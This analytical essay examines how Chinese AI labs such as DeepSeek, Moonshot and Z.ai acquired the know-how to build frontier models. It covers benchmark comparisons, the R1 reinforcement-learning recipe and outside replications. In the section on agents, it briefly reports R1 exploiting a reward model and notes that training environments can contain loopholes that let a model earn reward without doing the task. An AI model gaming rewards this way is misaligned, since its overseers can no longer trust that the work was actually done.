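DeepSeek was also never cut off from people trained abroad. Medical researchers call it contamination when patients in a trial who should go without a treatment get some of it anyway. DeepSeek is supposed to be the untreated patient, but several of its leading researchers had been at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, and China's AI companies are in close contact. On the tour described in Interconnects, Nathan Lambert visited Z.ai, Moonshot, Tsinghua University and three other developers in 36 hours, and researchers told his group that people often move between companies.

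A feature on Chinese AI founders in To Vima, a Greek newspaper, describes two links between DeepSeek and other Chinese labs. Liang Wenfeng talked with Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who co-founded Z.ai, in the year he started DeepSeek. DeepSeek later used a training technique that Moonshot, whose founder has an American doctorate, had improved.

Neither contact undermines the test by itself. Tang trained in China, and Moonshot publishes its methods, so DeepSeek could have learned the technique by reading. But suppose that contacts like these raise a home-trained team's chance of success under the strong claim from 0.05 to 0.3. After DeepSeek's success, the claim would then have a probability of 0.17 instead of 0.03. Defending the claim this way also changes it into the claim that a team needs veterans among its members or acquaintances. That version is harder to refute and less useful to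 a government, since no visa rule can stop engineers in Beijing from meeting each other.

Contamination also makes it wrong to count each Chinese laboratory as a separate success. Moonshot's K2 and K3 models use the mixture-of-experts design that DeepSeek had shown to work, and variants of DeepSeek's latent attention. *GLM-5 Scales Up* describes how Z.ai's model uses another DeepSeek design, sparse attention, which reduces computation by processing only the most relevant parts of a long text. If DeepSeek's papers made the other two companies' work easier, their successes are not fully independent of DeepSeek's. These cases do show that published designs can move between laboratories whose leaders trained in different countries.

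### Seven laboratories side by side

Comparing labs bears directly on the weak claim. The most convenient measure is the Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of office work, programming, science and general knowledge. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the fifth version on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points. The scores in this table use that version, and Alibaba's comes from TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Tencent's ranks are from Arena, a website where people vote between answers from unnamed models, as listed in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

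| Laboratory | Founder or research head | Staff | Latest model and standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng: Zhejiang University, then his own hedge fund | Mostly educated in China | V4.1-Flash: 32 |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin: Tsinghua, then a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon | Many current students | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 |
| Z.ai | Tang Jie: Tsinghua doctorate, then a professor there | Grew out of Tang's laboratory; many current students | GLM-5.3: 32 |
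| MiniMax | Yan Junjie: doctorate at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, then the computer-vision company SenseTime | Other founders also came from SenseTime | M3: below DeepSeek's V4-Flash in summer 2026 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Lin Junyang, technical lead in January 2026: Peking University. Jingren Zhou, head of the research academy: Columbia, then Microsoft | Many current students | Qwen4-Max: 43 |
| ByteDance (Seed) | Wu Yonghui: American doctorate, then Google until 2025 | Recruits from Google and Alibaba, and reportedly DeepSeek | Doubao: China's most popular chatbot in April 2026 |
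| Tencent | Yao Shunyu: Tsinghua, Princeton, then OpenAI | A second recruit from OpenAI; one of DeepSeek's core authors | Hy4: 26th for building web pages, 21st for agents |

MiniMax's place comes from Willison (2026), and Doubao's figure of more than 100 million daily users comes from The Star's *China's top AI players* (2026). Neither measures ability in a way that can be compared with an index score.

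### Whether returnees' laboratories do better

Moonshot, which a returnee leads, has the highest score, and Alibaba, where a returnee ran the research academy, comes second. DeepSeek and Z.ai, whose leaders never trained abroad, share the lowest score. The weak claim predicts this order, but only four laboratories have comparable scores. Six different pairs could take the top two places, so chance alone would put Moonshot and Alibaba there one time in six.

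The ranking also depends on the choice of models and tests. V4.1-Flash costs 60 cents per million output tokens, against $10 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. In August, DeepSeek's larger V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 each scored 53 on an earlier version of the index. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that in October Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the version about to be replaced, three points behind the leader. On the new version, it was 12 points behind.

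In Arena's overall ranking for the third week of November, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were tied at 1,482 points. In the ranking for building web pages, Qwen4-Max led Kimi by 68 points, which on Arena's scale means that voters would prefer its work about 60 per cent of the time. Tencent's Hy4 had 1,650 points in that ranking and DeepSeek's cheap model had 1,658, a difference within the margin of error. Tencent, with its OpenAI veterans and a great deal of money, was therefore not yet ahead of DeepSeek, although it may not have had enough time.

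The lead has also moved between different kinds of laboratory. In February 2026 GLM-5 took first place among open-weight models with 50 points, passing Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at 47. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at cybersecurity in October, before Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro. Tang said in January that the Chinese models were chasing one another and that "sometimes one is ahead, sometimes another", in ChinaTalk's translation.

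### Money, chips, age and biography

Even a clear and lasting advantage for returnees would be hard to interpret. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance can pay for models out of other businesses, while Tang had to raise money, about $1.25 billion by mid-2025. The companies' finances are also linked. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) studied five companies that train frontier models and found that Tencent had invested in all of them. A degree from a famous American university may also help a founder raise money. If so, returnees' models could be better only because their laboratories are better equipped.

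Computing power is even harder to compare, because the companies do not publish how much each model used. Researchers at Alibaba and Z.ai said in a To Vima feature that they often get a fifth of the high-end chips available to their counterparts at OpenAI and Google. That estimate is too rough to explain an 11-point difference between the two companies' models.

Z.ai had a four-year start on Moonshot and DeepSeek but evidently did not stay ahead of them. Tang's laboratory stopped its internationally successful research on graph neural networks in 2019 and turned to large models, while Moonshot and DeepSeek were founded in 2023. Either early experience lost its value quickly as methods changed, or something else at the younger companies made up for having less of it.

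A founder's biography is also a crude measure of the know-how in a laboratory. Yang, who leads the most successful returnee laboratory, is the best example of a useful returnee, because as a doctoral student he developed XLNet, a 2019 language model, with researchers at Google. But he had first learned to do research at Tsinghua under Tang, the most prominent home-trained professor, and he helped with Tang's work again after he came home. The home-trained interns whom Interconnected described also do much of the daily work at Yang's laboratory.

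Studying a change within one company avoids some of these problems. ByteDance brought a researcher home from Google and within a year had a powerful video generator, which Hollywood studios now use. That fits the weak claim well. But ByteDance also had money and enormous experience with video from owning TikTok, and nobody knows what it would have built without the recruit.

### Six companies named in advance

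The best way to avoid picking labs because they succeeded is to start from a list made before the results were known. One such list is the six Chinese start-ups that investors and journalists were calling the "AI Tigers" by 2024. Lockwood notes that DeepSeek was not among them. The list favours companies that could raise money, but nobody chose them for having reached the frontier.

To see how they fared, readers can look for them in the timeline of key open-weight models from February 2023 to August 2026 in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026).

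| Company | Founder's background | Models on the timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Home-trained | GLM-4.5, GLM-5, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 |
| Moonshot | Returnee | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 |
| MiniMax | Home-trained | MiniMax-M1 |
| Baichuan | Home-trained | None |
| 01.AI | American doctorate; Apple, Microsoft and Google | None |
| StepFun | Long career at Microsoft in Beijing | None |

Two of the three companies with home-trained founders appear on the timeline, compared with one of the three whose founders had studied abroad or worked for American companies. Six cases are too few to show that foreign experience is a handicap, and one expert chose the timeline's entries. MiniMax's success is also doubtful, since it has only one entry, from June 2025. Still, this result would be surprising if experience at the leading companies were a large advantage.

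01.AI is the most informative case. Its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, set up Microsoft's Beijing laboratory and later ran Google's business in China. Few people were better placed to bring know-how home. Yet in early 2025 the company gave up training very large models, which Lee thought only the biggest technology companies could afford. Its failure is evidence that such a background is not enough to reach the frontier, but it reveals little about whether the background helps, because 01.AI ran short of money for computing before anyone could tell.

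Baichuan is a comparable case with a different outcome. Its founder, Wang Xiaochuan, who studied at Tsinghua and built the search engine Sogou, had the same papers and open weights as Liang, but his company turned to medical AI. So publications are not enough for every capable home-trained team, though Baichuan too may have stopped for commercial reasons.

### Rich companies that fell short

Some American companies have had the papers, the weights and far more money than any Chinese start-up. Nvidia, for example, also makes the chips that everyone else is short of. Yet in the summer of 2026 its best open model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, scored 38 on the Intelligence Index, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 had passed 50, according to the market analysts Counterpoint Research. Counterpoint attributes the gap to incentives more than ability, since American companies earn their money by selling access to closed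 models. That explains why OpenAI keeps its best model closed, but it explains Nvidia's score less well, unless Nvidia never meant to spend what a frontier model costs.

Amazon's open model Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December 2026, is a milder case. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Two days after its release, Ergo was 177 days behind, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Ergo only just qualifies as near the frontier by the standard applied to DeepSeek's V4, which was three to six months behind. Amazon can hire in the same cities as OpenAI and Anthropic without needing visas, yet Kimi's developer, a Chinese start-up, was about three months ahead of it.

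Meta had been near the frontier and fell back. Raschka puts its Llama 3.1 only 71 days behind the frontier at its release in July 2024, compared with 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 six months later. No later Meta model appears on Lambert's timeline. Meta still had access to papers and chips, and its staff included people who had just trained one of the best open models in the world. If the rumours of infighting on the Llama team are right, the group's know-how stopped being useful when its members stopped working together.

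Meta then hired its rivals' researchers at enormous expense, and in November 2026 its Muse Wonder ranked fourth on Arena, above every Chinese model. This is perhaps the best evidence for the weak claim. But Meta also reorganised its AI division and spent heavily on computing over the same period, and any of these changes could have produced the recovery.

### What a team needs before it can use the papers

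These cases fit Cohen and Levinthal's idea that a firm needs absorptive capacity to use what others publish. They also argued that a firm's capacity is more than the sum of its employees', because it depends on how well they share knowledge. A firm with money can buy chips and hire people immediately, but a team that has trained several generations of models together takes years to form.

The Chinese laboratories that succeeded describe this kind of learning. Lin told the Beijing conference in January that his team at Alibaba lacked the resources to run every experiment on a model with seven billion parameters, so it tested ideas on one with 1.8 billion. A team that works this way for years learns which results from a small model still hold in a large one. Users of Z.ai's GLM-4.5 found that it could not write a working version of the game Plants vs. Zombies from a single request. Z.ai's engineers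 concluded that real programming involved problems the model's training had missed, so they collected many programming environments and trained the model in them. A paper can recommend this kind of training, but each team has to find out where its own model fails.

Absorptive capacity can also come from hiring, so the failures do not isolate the effect of mobility. An experienced recruit adds to what a team already knows, as do five years of the team's own experiments. When a company falls short, an outsider can tell only that it had too little of something. Nvidia may have lacked veterans or ambition, while 01.AI had a veteran at the top but lacked money. Public records also do not show how many people at each company had ever trained a frontier model, so nobody can check whether the failures had fewer of them than the successes.

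A better test would follow two similar companies, of which only one hires such people. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the hiring company's lags behind the frontier before and after, and $B_0$ and $B_1$ are the other company's, the effect of hiring on the lag is roughly

$$(A_1 - A_0) - (B_1 - B_0)$$

The subtraction removes whatever affected both companies, such as a new paper that everyone read, and a negative result means that hiring helped. Tencent could be the first company, since the dates when it hired from OpenAI and DeepSeek are roughly known. The second would have to be about as rich, have a similar supply of chips and have hired no veterans over the same period. China has no obvious candidate, because ByteDance has recruited from Google and a Microsoft veteran ran Alibaba's research academy long before Qwen existed.

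## How Chinese labs rebuilt an unpublished method for reasoning models

The release of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 created conditions closer to an experiment than any comparison of companies. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 but kept the training method secret. About ten weeks later, DeepSeek put a preview of R1 online. In the same week of January 2025, DeepSeek published its method for R1 and Moonshot published its method for Kimi k1.5. Both models did about as well as o1 on competition mathematics. The two teams knew that such a model was possible and could put questions to o1, but they had no description of how to build one. Unless someone from OpenAI helped them, they acquired the know-how without anyone bringing it to them.

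### What was public by January 2025

OpenAI disclosed the general idea behind o1 in its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which attributes the model's ability to large-scale reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The training improved o1's chain of thought, the working it writes before it answers. Results kept improving as OpenAI used more computing power for this training and as the model spent longer on each question.

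OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought from ordinary users, but it also published some complete examples. In one, o1 works out a cipher from a single example. It considers an anagram, tries taking every other letter, and adds up the letters' positions in the alphabet before finding that averaging the positions in each pair gives the right letter (O is 15 and Y is 25, so OY stands for T, the 20th). Later it counts 22 letters in a word, cannot pair them up, numbers them one by one and finds only 20. An attentive reader could see that the model caught its own mistakes within one continuous text, with no sign of a separate program comparing alternatives.

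Sequoia Capital interviewed OpenAI's researchers and reported that backtracking and self-correction had emerged when o1 had more time to think. Tong, an outside researcher, collected OpenAI's statements on the subject, including one that reinforcement learning had taught o1 to try a different approach when the current one was failing.

Two older papers were also relevant. In 2023 OpenAI published a method for checking reasoning step by step, based on about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in mathematical solutions. In February 2024 DeepSeek's own paper on mathematics introduced GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that raised a small model's score on the MATH problems from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent. *T1* (2025), by a Tsinghua University group that was also trying to scale up reinforcement learning, cites the DeepSeek paper among earlier studies with relatively modest improvements.

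Outsiders tried to infer o1's design from these hints, as Nathan Lambert did from the announcement in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*. Three months after o1 appeared, capable people still disagreed about whether it used explicit search, a basic part of the design. Explicit search works roughly as in a chess program, which explores many possible continuations and pursues the promising ones. *o1 a technical primer* concluded that o1 used none and had instead learned to search within its chain of thought. But *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a roadmap to reproducing o1 led by researchers at Fudan University, still treated search as one of four main components in December.

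### How R1 learned to reason

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models built on the V3 base model. R1-Zero learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, in a loop:

1. The model receives a question whose answer a program can check, such as a competition mathematics problem.
2. It writes 16 answers, each with its working.
3. The program gives an answer 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if not, and adds a reward for setting out the working in the required format. For programming questions, it runs the code on test cases.
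4. GRPO compares each answer's score with the average of its group.
5. Training makes the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable, and the loop begins again.

The comparison in the fourth step produces a number called the advantage. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of answers and std is their standard deviation. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are right. Leaving the format reward aside, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each right answer has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$ and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. If only one of the eight were right, its advantage would be +2.65, so a rare success has more influence than a common one. If all eight are right, or all wrong,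 no answer is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

Training then changes the model to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \left[\min\left(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\right) - \beta D_i\right]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the answer's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability when it was generated. The clip function limits how much a single update can raise the objective by moving this ratio away from 1, and $\varepsilon$ sets the limit. $D_i$ measures how far the model has drifted from an earlier copy, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized.

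The usual method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict from a partial answer how well the finished answer will score. This is hard when later parts of the answer may contradict earlier ones. GRPO doesn't need this second model, which saves memory and computation.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and about 16 answers per question, for about 5.3 million answers in all. It had no examples of good reasoning to imitate, but its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives. One intermediate version wrote "Wait, wait" partway through an algebra problem and went back over its steps.

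The loop needs a base model that is sometimes right. If the model solves a question with probability $p$, the chance of at least one right answer among 16 is

$$1 - (1-p)^{16}$$

In 16 attempts, a model has a 93 per cent chance of getting at least one correct answer to a question that it solves 15.6 per cent of the time, but only a 1.6 per cent chance for one that it solves once in a thousand attempts. A team without a strong base model could therefore know the whole method and get little from it. Lambert's *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*, in Interconnects, likewise lists a very strong base model that can handle long texts as a precondition. The need for a strong base model is a case of absorptive capacity, and it may be one reason earlier studies with weaker models found only modest gains.

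R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, the team went back to the base model and added more training stages. The table gives scores on two benchmarks after each stage. AIME 2024 is an American mathematics competition, and AlpacaEval measures how often an automated judge prefers a model's answers to general requests over those of a reference model.

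| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning alone | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| R1-Dev1 | Thousands of readable worked examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1-Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1-Dev3 | About 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them reasoning | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8% | 87.6% |

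Most of the extra work made R1 more pleasant to use but hardly improved its mathematics. The important discovery for reasoning was the simple loop behind R1-Zero.

### Results beside o1

The V3 base model had started at 15.6 per cent on AIME 2024. *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reported 77.5 per cent for Moonshot's model and 74.4 per cent for o1. The competition has only 30 problems, so R1's 5.4-point lead over that o1 score is fewer than two problems. R1-Zero reached 86.7 per cent when the team took the most common of 16 answers to each problem.

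The scores are now dated, but they show that two Chinese companies had matched o1 on this kind of problem within about four months. The final training was also cheap for a company that already had V3. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts its cost at $294,000, about 5 per cent of the cost of V3's final run. That figure excludes any spending on failed experiments.

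### Discovery, hints or inside help

The two teams may have discovered the method independently, worked it out from OpenAI's hints, or learned it from people or model outputs that came from OpenAI.

DeepSeek discovered part of the method independently, because it had published GRPO seven months before o1 appeared. *DeepSeek-R1* also records who contributed what. Junxiao Song, who invented GRPO, introduced rule-based rewards for mathematics. Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo showed that scoring only the final result is enough to produce long chains of thought. Zhibin Gou proposed a much looser clipping limit. These detailed credits suggest that DeepSeek did real research in Hangzhou, but they don't show what prompted it.

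The timing makes a completely independent discovery unlikely. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had presented a model that reasoned at length before OpenAI's o1, and both presented one in November 2024. Moonshot's first attempt, K0-math, went back over faulty logic and tried again when it made an error, according to KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid, but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder*. In Moonshot's own tests, it reached 83 per cent of the AIME score of o1-mini, the smaller version of o1. DeepSeek's base models had also been improving that year, so it might have arrived at reasoning models soon anyway. But chance is an unlikely explanation for both companies doing so in the same month, just after OpenAI had shown that it worked.

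OpenAI's hints explain the timing well, since earlier results had given little reason to invest heavily in reinforcement learning. The hints did not specify the rewards, the questions or the size of the groups, and the Fudan roadmap shows how easily a reader could choose a different approach. Each team had to find these details by experiment.

Du and colleagues at Moonshot dropped tree search, the model that predicts scores, and the practice of marking individual steps. A step checker would penalise a model for a mistaken step even if the model later corrected it and reached the right answer. Reasoning models have to learn to recover from mistakes, so the team judged only the final result. It also reasoned that a model with room for a long chain of thought can try one idea after another in plain text, which makes a separate search program unnecessary.

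DeepSeek's team reached nearly the same design after failed attempts to use step checkers and tree search, which its January 2025 preprint described. These failures are some of the best evidence against inside help, because an informant at OpenAI could have spared the team both. None of R1's authors is known to have worked at OpenAI. But a conversation at a conference would leave no record, and both companies could have heard the same rumour that search was unnecessary.

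The know-how more plausibly reached Chinese labs through model outputs than through people. Some researchers trained models directly on o1's outputs, though DeepSeek denies doing so for R1. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that V3 may have learned something indirectly from OpenAI answers on web pages, and reinforcement learning could then have strengthened any useful patterns. But o1's full reasoning was available for only a few examples.

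Both teams probably learned where to look from OpenAI's announcement and worked out the method through their own experiments. DeepSeek already had a suitable algorithm and a strong base model, and Moonshot had specialised in long texts. Other teams later rebuilt R1 without o1's answers, which makes secret copying less necessary as an explanation. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who refereed the paper for *Nature*, told Scientific American that he could not be completely certain that R1 had not been trained on OpenAI's examples, but that the replications suggested such training was unnecessary.

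### Two designs that began at DeepSeek

While hints about reasoning reached Hangzhou from OpenAI, two of DeepSeek's own designs spread from there to other laboratories.

The first is multi-head latent attention, V2's way of saving memory on long texts. An ordinary model stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token, a key and a value, in each of its many attention heads. To process a new token, it compares that token's query with the keys to decide which earlier tokens matter, and the values supply their content. DeepSeek's model instead stores one short list, $c_t$, from which it could reconstruct both:

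$$c_t = W_D h_t, \qquad k_t = W_K c_t, \qquad v_t = W_V c_t$$

where $h_t$ represents token $t$ inside the network and each $W$ is a matrix that the model learns. Reconstructing every key would be slow, but the model does not have to. A query $q$ matches a key to the degree

$$q^\top k_t = q^\top W_K c_t = (W_K^\top q)^\top c_t$$

so the model can transform the query once and compare it directly with the short lists. One difficulty is that the usual way of recording word order rotates each key by an angle that depends on its position, which breaks this shortcut. DeepSeek's engineers solved it by storing a small extra key that carries only the position.

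In a model with 60 layers and 32 attention heads, each using 128 numbers for a key and 128 for a value, ordinary attention stores 8,192 numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek's method stores 576, or 7 per cent as many, with 512 for the short list and 64 for position. For a text of 128,000 tokens, at two bytes per number, the memory needed falls from 126 gigabytes to 9. An Nvidia H800, the chip on which DeepSeek mainly trained R1, holds 80 gigabytes. Many companies already used a simpler method in which several heads share keys and values, so they had less to gain.

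Chinese companies had rarely altered the attention mechanism. An AI researcher quoted by ChinaTalk said that most managers would have stopped an idea for changing it at the planning stage for lack of confidence. That suggests DeepSeek's advantage lay partly in its willingness to spend months on an uncertain project, which is harder to pass on through a paper than a formula is.

The second design concerns the router in a mixture-of-experts model. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which saves a great deal of computing. But without some correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, so the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. The usual remedy is to penalise uneven use during training. This balances the load but also pulls the model away from the routing that gives the best predictions.

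DeepSeek's engineers avoided most of that conflict by giving each expert an adjustable handicap. The router chooses the experts with the highest values of

$$s_i + b_i$$

where $s_i$ measures how well expert $i$ suits the token and $b_i$ is the handicap. After each training step, the system lowers $b_i$ slightly for overworked experts and raises it for idle ones. Suppose one expert scores 0.60 for a token and another 0.55. If the first is overworked for 60 steps and loses 0.001 each time, its total falls to 0.54 and the token goes to the second. The handicap affects only the choice of experts. The weight given to each chosen expert's output still depends on $s_i$, so the correction does not distort the calculation itself. V3 kept a very small penalty as well, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

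### Outside teams rebuild R1

After DeepSeek published R1, outsiders were the ones trying to reproduce a working method, and they had DeepSeek's paper and weights but not its training code or data. In May 2025, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) surveyed many replications, including Hugging Face's Open-R1, as well as several modified versions of GRPO and PPO.

Two of these projects, DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, allow a close comparison because they started from the same open base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, on which DeepSeek had tried its own method. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua made DAPO, and researchers at StepFun and Tsinghua made Open-Reasoner-Zero.

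| Reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own run | 47% |
| DAPO team, plain GRPO | 30% |
| DAPO team, after its changes | 50% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 48% |

The second row shows how much the paper left out. A competent team that followed the published algorithm got only about two-thirds of DeepSeek's score, then closed the gap by experiment within two months of R1's release. The largest single gain, from 42 to 50 per cent, came from discarding questions whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong. GRPO gives every answer to such a question an advantage of zero, so these questions had been wasting part of each training step.

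Outsiders also worked out details that DeepSeek disclosed only later. The DAPO team found that the usual clipping limit of 0.2 held back unlikely but useful words, so it raised the upper limit to 0.28. The longer version of *DeepSeek-R1*, published after peer review, reported that DeepSeek had set its limit at 10 for the first stage of R1's training and that a low value made the model perform worse. The two teams chose very different values, but both had found that a low limit caused problems.

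Open-Reasoner-Zero is a second example. It used PPO with a setting called lambda at 1, while most public code used 0.95. Lambda controls how much the training relies on the second model's predictions rather than the final result, and at 1 it relies on the final result. DeepSeek later found in tests that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at 0.95 and nearly as well at 1. A reader who kept the default could have concluded that PPO was unsuitable for reasoning. Lambda is a small detail that matters, like the lead in Collins's laser, but a team can find the right value by trying a few.

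Some parts of the recipe proved less dependable than R1's success suggested. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by researchers who included a Tsinghua student on an internship at Carnegie Mellon, found that more training tends to produce reasoning ability but does not guarantee it. The team had to adjust the rewards to keep answer length stable. It also found that worked examples were not necessary but made training much easier.

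The training data remain the largest omission. The expanded R1 paper lists the number of training questions by type, including 26,000 in mathematics and 17,000 in programming, but doesn't release the questions themselves. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?*, a researcher in AI governance complains that readers cannot tell where the data came from or how DeepSeek collected them. For a team trying to rebuild the model, replacing the data is mostly a matter of labour, since public competitions supply plenty of questions with known answers.

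These replications are good evidence that organisations can learn a training method from a paper, but they cover only part of what DeepSeek did. The teams downloaded a finished base model and so avoided the hardest and most expensive stage. Some projects, including much of Open-R1, also trained on R1's own answers, which tests distillation more than the paper. Several of the teams worked in Beijing, so some of their members may have known people at DeepSeek. Personal contact is a less convincing explanation for the American groups that had similar success with smaller models.

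DeepSeek's architecture reached others in the same way. Andrew Carr, a former OpenAI employee, read the V2 paper and applied its training setup to his own models, according to ChinaTalk. R1 also influenced Moonshot's strategy. After R1 overshadowed its chatbot, Moonshot narrowed its focus to the model, reports Liu Mo (2026), who spent 100 hours inside the company for the Chinese magazine *Renwu*. One of Moonshot's algorithm researchers told Liu, "In a way, DeepSeek saved us." The company later built K2 on DeepSeek's designs.

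### From answers to agents

R1 could not use tools such as search engines, and it was hardly better than V3 at software engineering. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the second weakness to the time needed to check software work. A program can check a numerical answer instantly, but to check a software repair it has to run the project's tests, and reinforcement learning needs millions of such checks.

Agents, which carry out a series of actions on a computer, make this problem worse. They need an environment to act in, a task, and a reliable way to tell whether they have completed it. Ordinary text contains few records of such work, so Moonshot generated artificial ones for K2 and had the model criticise its own results where no simple rule applied. For V3.2, in December 2025, DeepSeek built more than 1,800 artificial environments with about 85,000 tasks. It still trained the model with a version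 of GRPO, which had hardly changed in nearly two years, but preparing material for the model to practise on now took far more work.

This changes what a follower has to learn. The R1 loop takes five steps to describe, and an outsider can test it on a few thousand public questions. A large collection of environments is harder to copy from a paper, and any of them can contain a loophole that lets a model earn the reward without doing the task. DeepSeek's researchers had already seen R1 exploit a reward model this way when they trained it too long on general requests, so they used that kind of reward only in the last 400 training steps. Followers can still study how a rival's agent behaves, and American companies accuse several Chinese companies of collecting their models' outputs on a large scale.

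V4's limit of a million tokens leaves room for the long record of actions that an agent builds up. In the example above, latent attention alone would need 69 gigabytes to store a million tokens, so a design that had seemed more than adequate in 2024 was no longer sufficient.

Moonshot's engineers have had to rescue unstable training runs, as DeepSeek's did with V4. According to Liu, they start each day of a major run by checking a dashboard of hundreds of thousands of measurements, and some print out the individual tokens that caused an extreme reaction. During one run, they switched important parameters from 16-bit to 32-bit precision halfway through to keep it stable. One engineer, whom Liu calls Dan, joined straight from university, where he had trained models of about seven billion parameters on 32 chips, and had to learn to manage far larger models on the job. Liu's portrait is admiring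 and relies on what employees chose to tell, but it fits DeepSeek's own account of V4. In both accounts, people learned to rescue large training runs when their own went wrong, working in Beijing or Hangzhou with colleagues who were often nearly as young as they were.

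## Whether the remaining gap is know-how or computing power

Chinese laboratories have rebuilt reasoning models and trained very large base models, but the best American models are still ahead. Estimates of the lead range from under two months to two years.

Raschka's figure for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is one of several estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, averaged the lag of the best open-weight models on its own capabilities index. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private. These studies compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is a fair stand-in for comparing China with the United States because Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models.

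| Measure | Lag |
|---|---|
| Raschka: Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI: average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*: public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*: private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Barry, for Epoch AI: cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| DeepSeek's technical report: V4's reasoning, April 2026 | 3–6 months |
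| Liang Wenfeng's estimate of May 2026, as Zhang reports it | 12–18 months |

### Why the measures differ

Some of the difference depends on which date is used. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the figure grows by one every day until a better open model appears. Willison noted that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, when it was 52 days behind.

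The choice of tests matters more, since open models trailed by nearly twice as long on private benchmarks as on public ones. Developers can train models on public questions or on data that resembles them, so public scores may rise faster than general ability. Closed laboratories can do this too, but the longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that it inflates open models' scores more.

Tests also go out of date. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, therefore compares models within separate eras and gives the best result in each era a score of 100. On this scale, DeepSeek's V3 had nearly caught GPT-4o by December 2024, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. But OpenAI had shown o1 three months earlier, and V3 would have scored well below it on tests that rewarded long reasoning.

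The studies of open-weight models also compare them only with publicly available closed models. American laboratories have stronger unreleased models, and Raschka acknowledges that these laboratories may have reached Kimi's score earlier in private. The gap between the laboratories is therefore probably longer than the gap between their products, unless Chinese companies hold back finished models for just as long.

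### Liang's own estimate

Summaries of the leaked investor meeting disagree about Liang's estimate of the lag because he gave several. In the Chinese transcript, he puts it at 12 months, then 12 to 18 months, then 6 to 12 months. He then rounds it to two years, and finally settles on one to two years with a twentieth of America's computing power. Some of these numbers may be transcription errors.

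Liang calls the last version a "narrative", and he seems to have meant it as one. He wanted DeepSeek to be able to tell a better story later, in which it lagged by three to six months and had computing power equal to a larger fraction of America's. Elsewhere in the meeting he said that Chinese models might be able to replace foreign ones before the end of the year, which is hard to reconcile with a lag of 18 months.

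Liang may also have been thinking of a different rival from those in DeepSeek's technical report, which compares V4 with models on sale. He told the investors that DeepSeek would end up close to its competitors among models of similar size, but that a much larger, unreleased model was well ahead.

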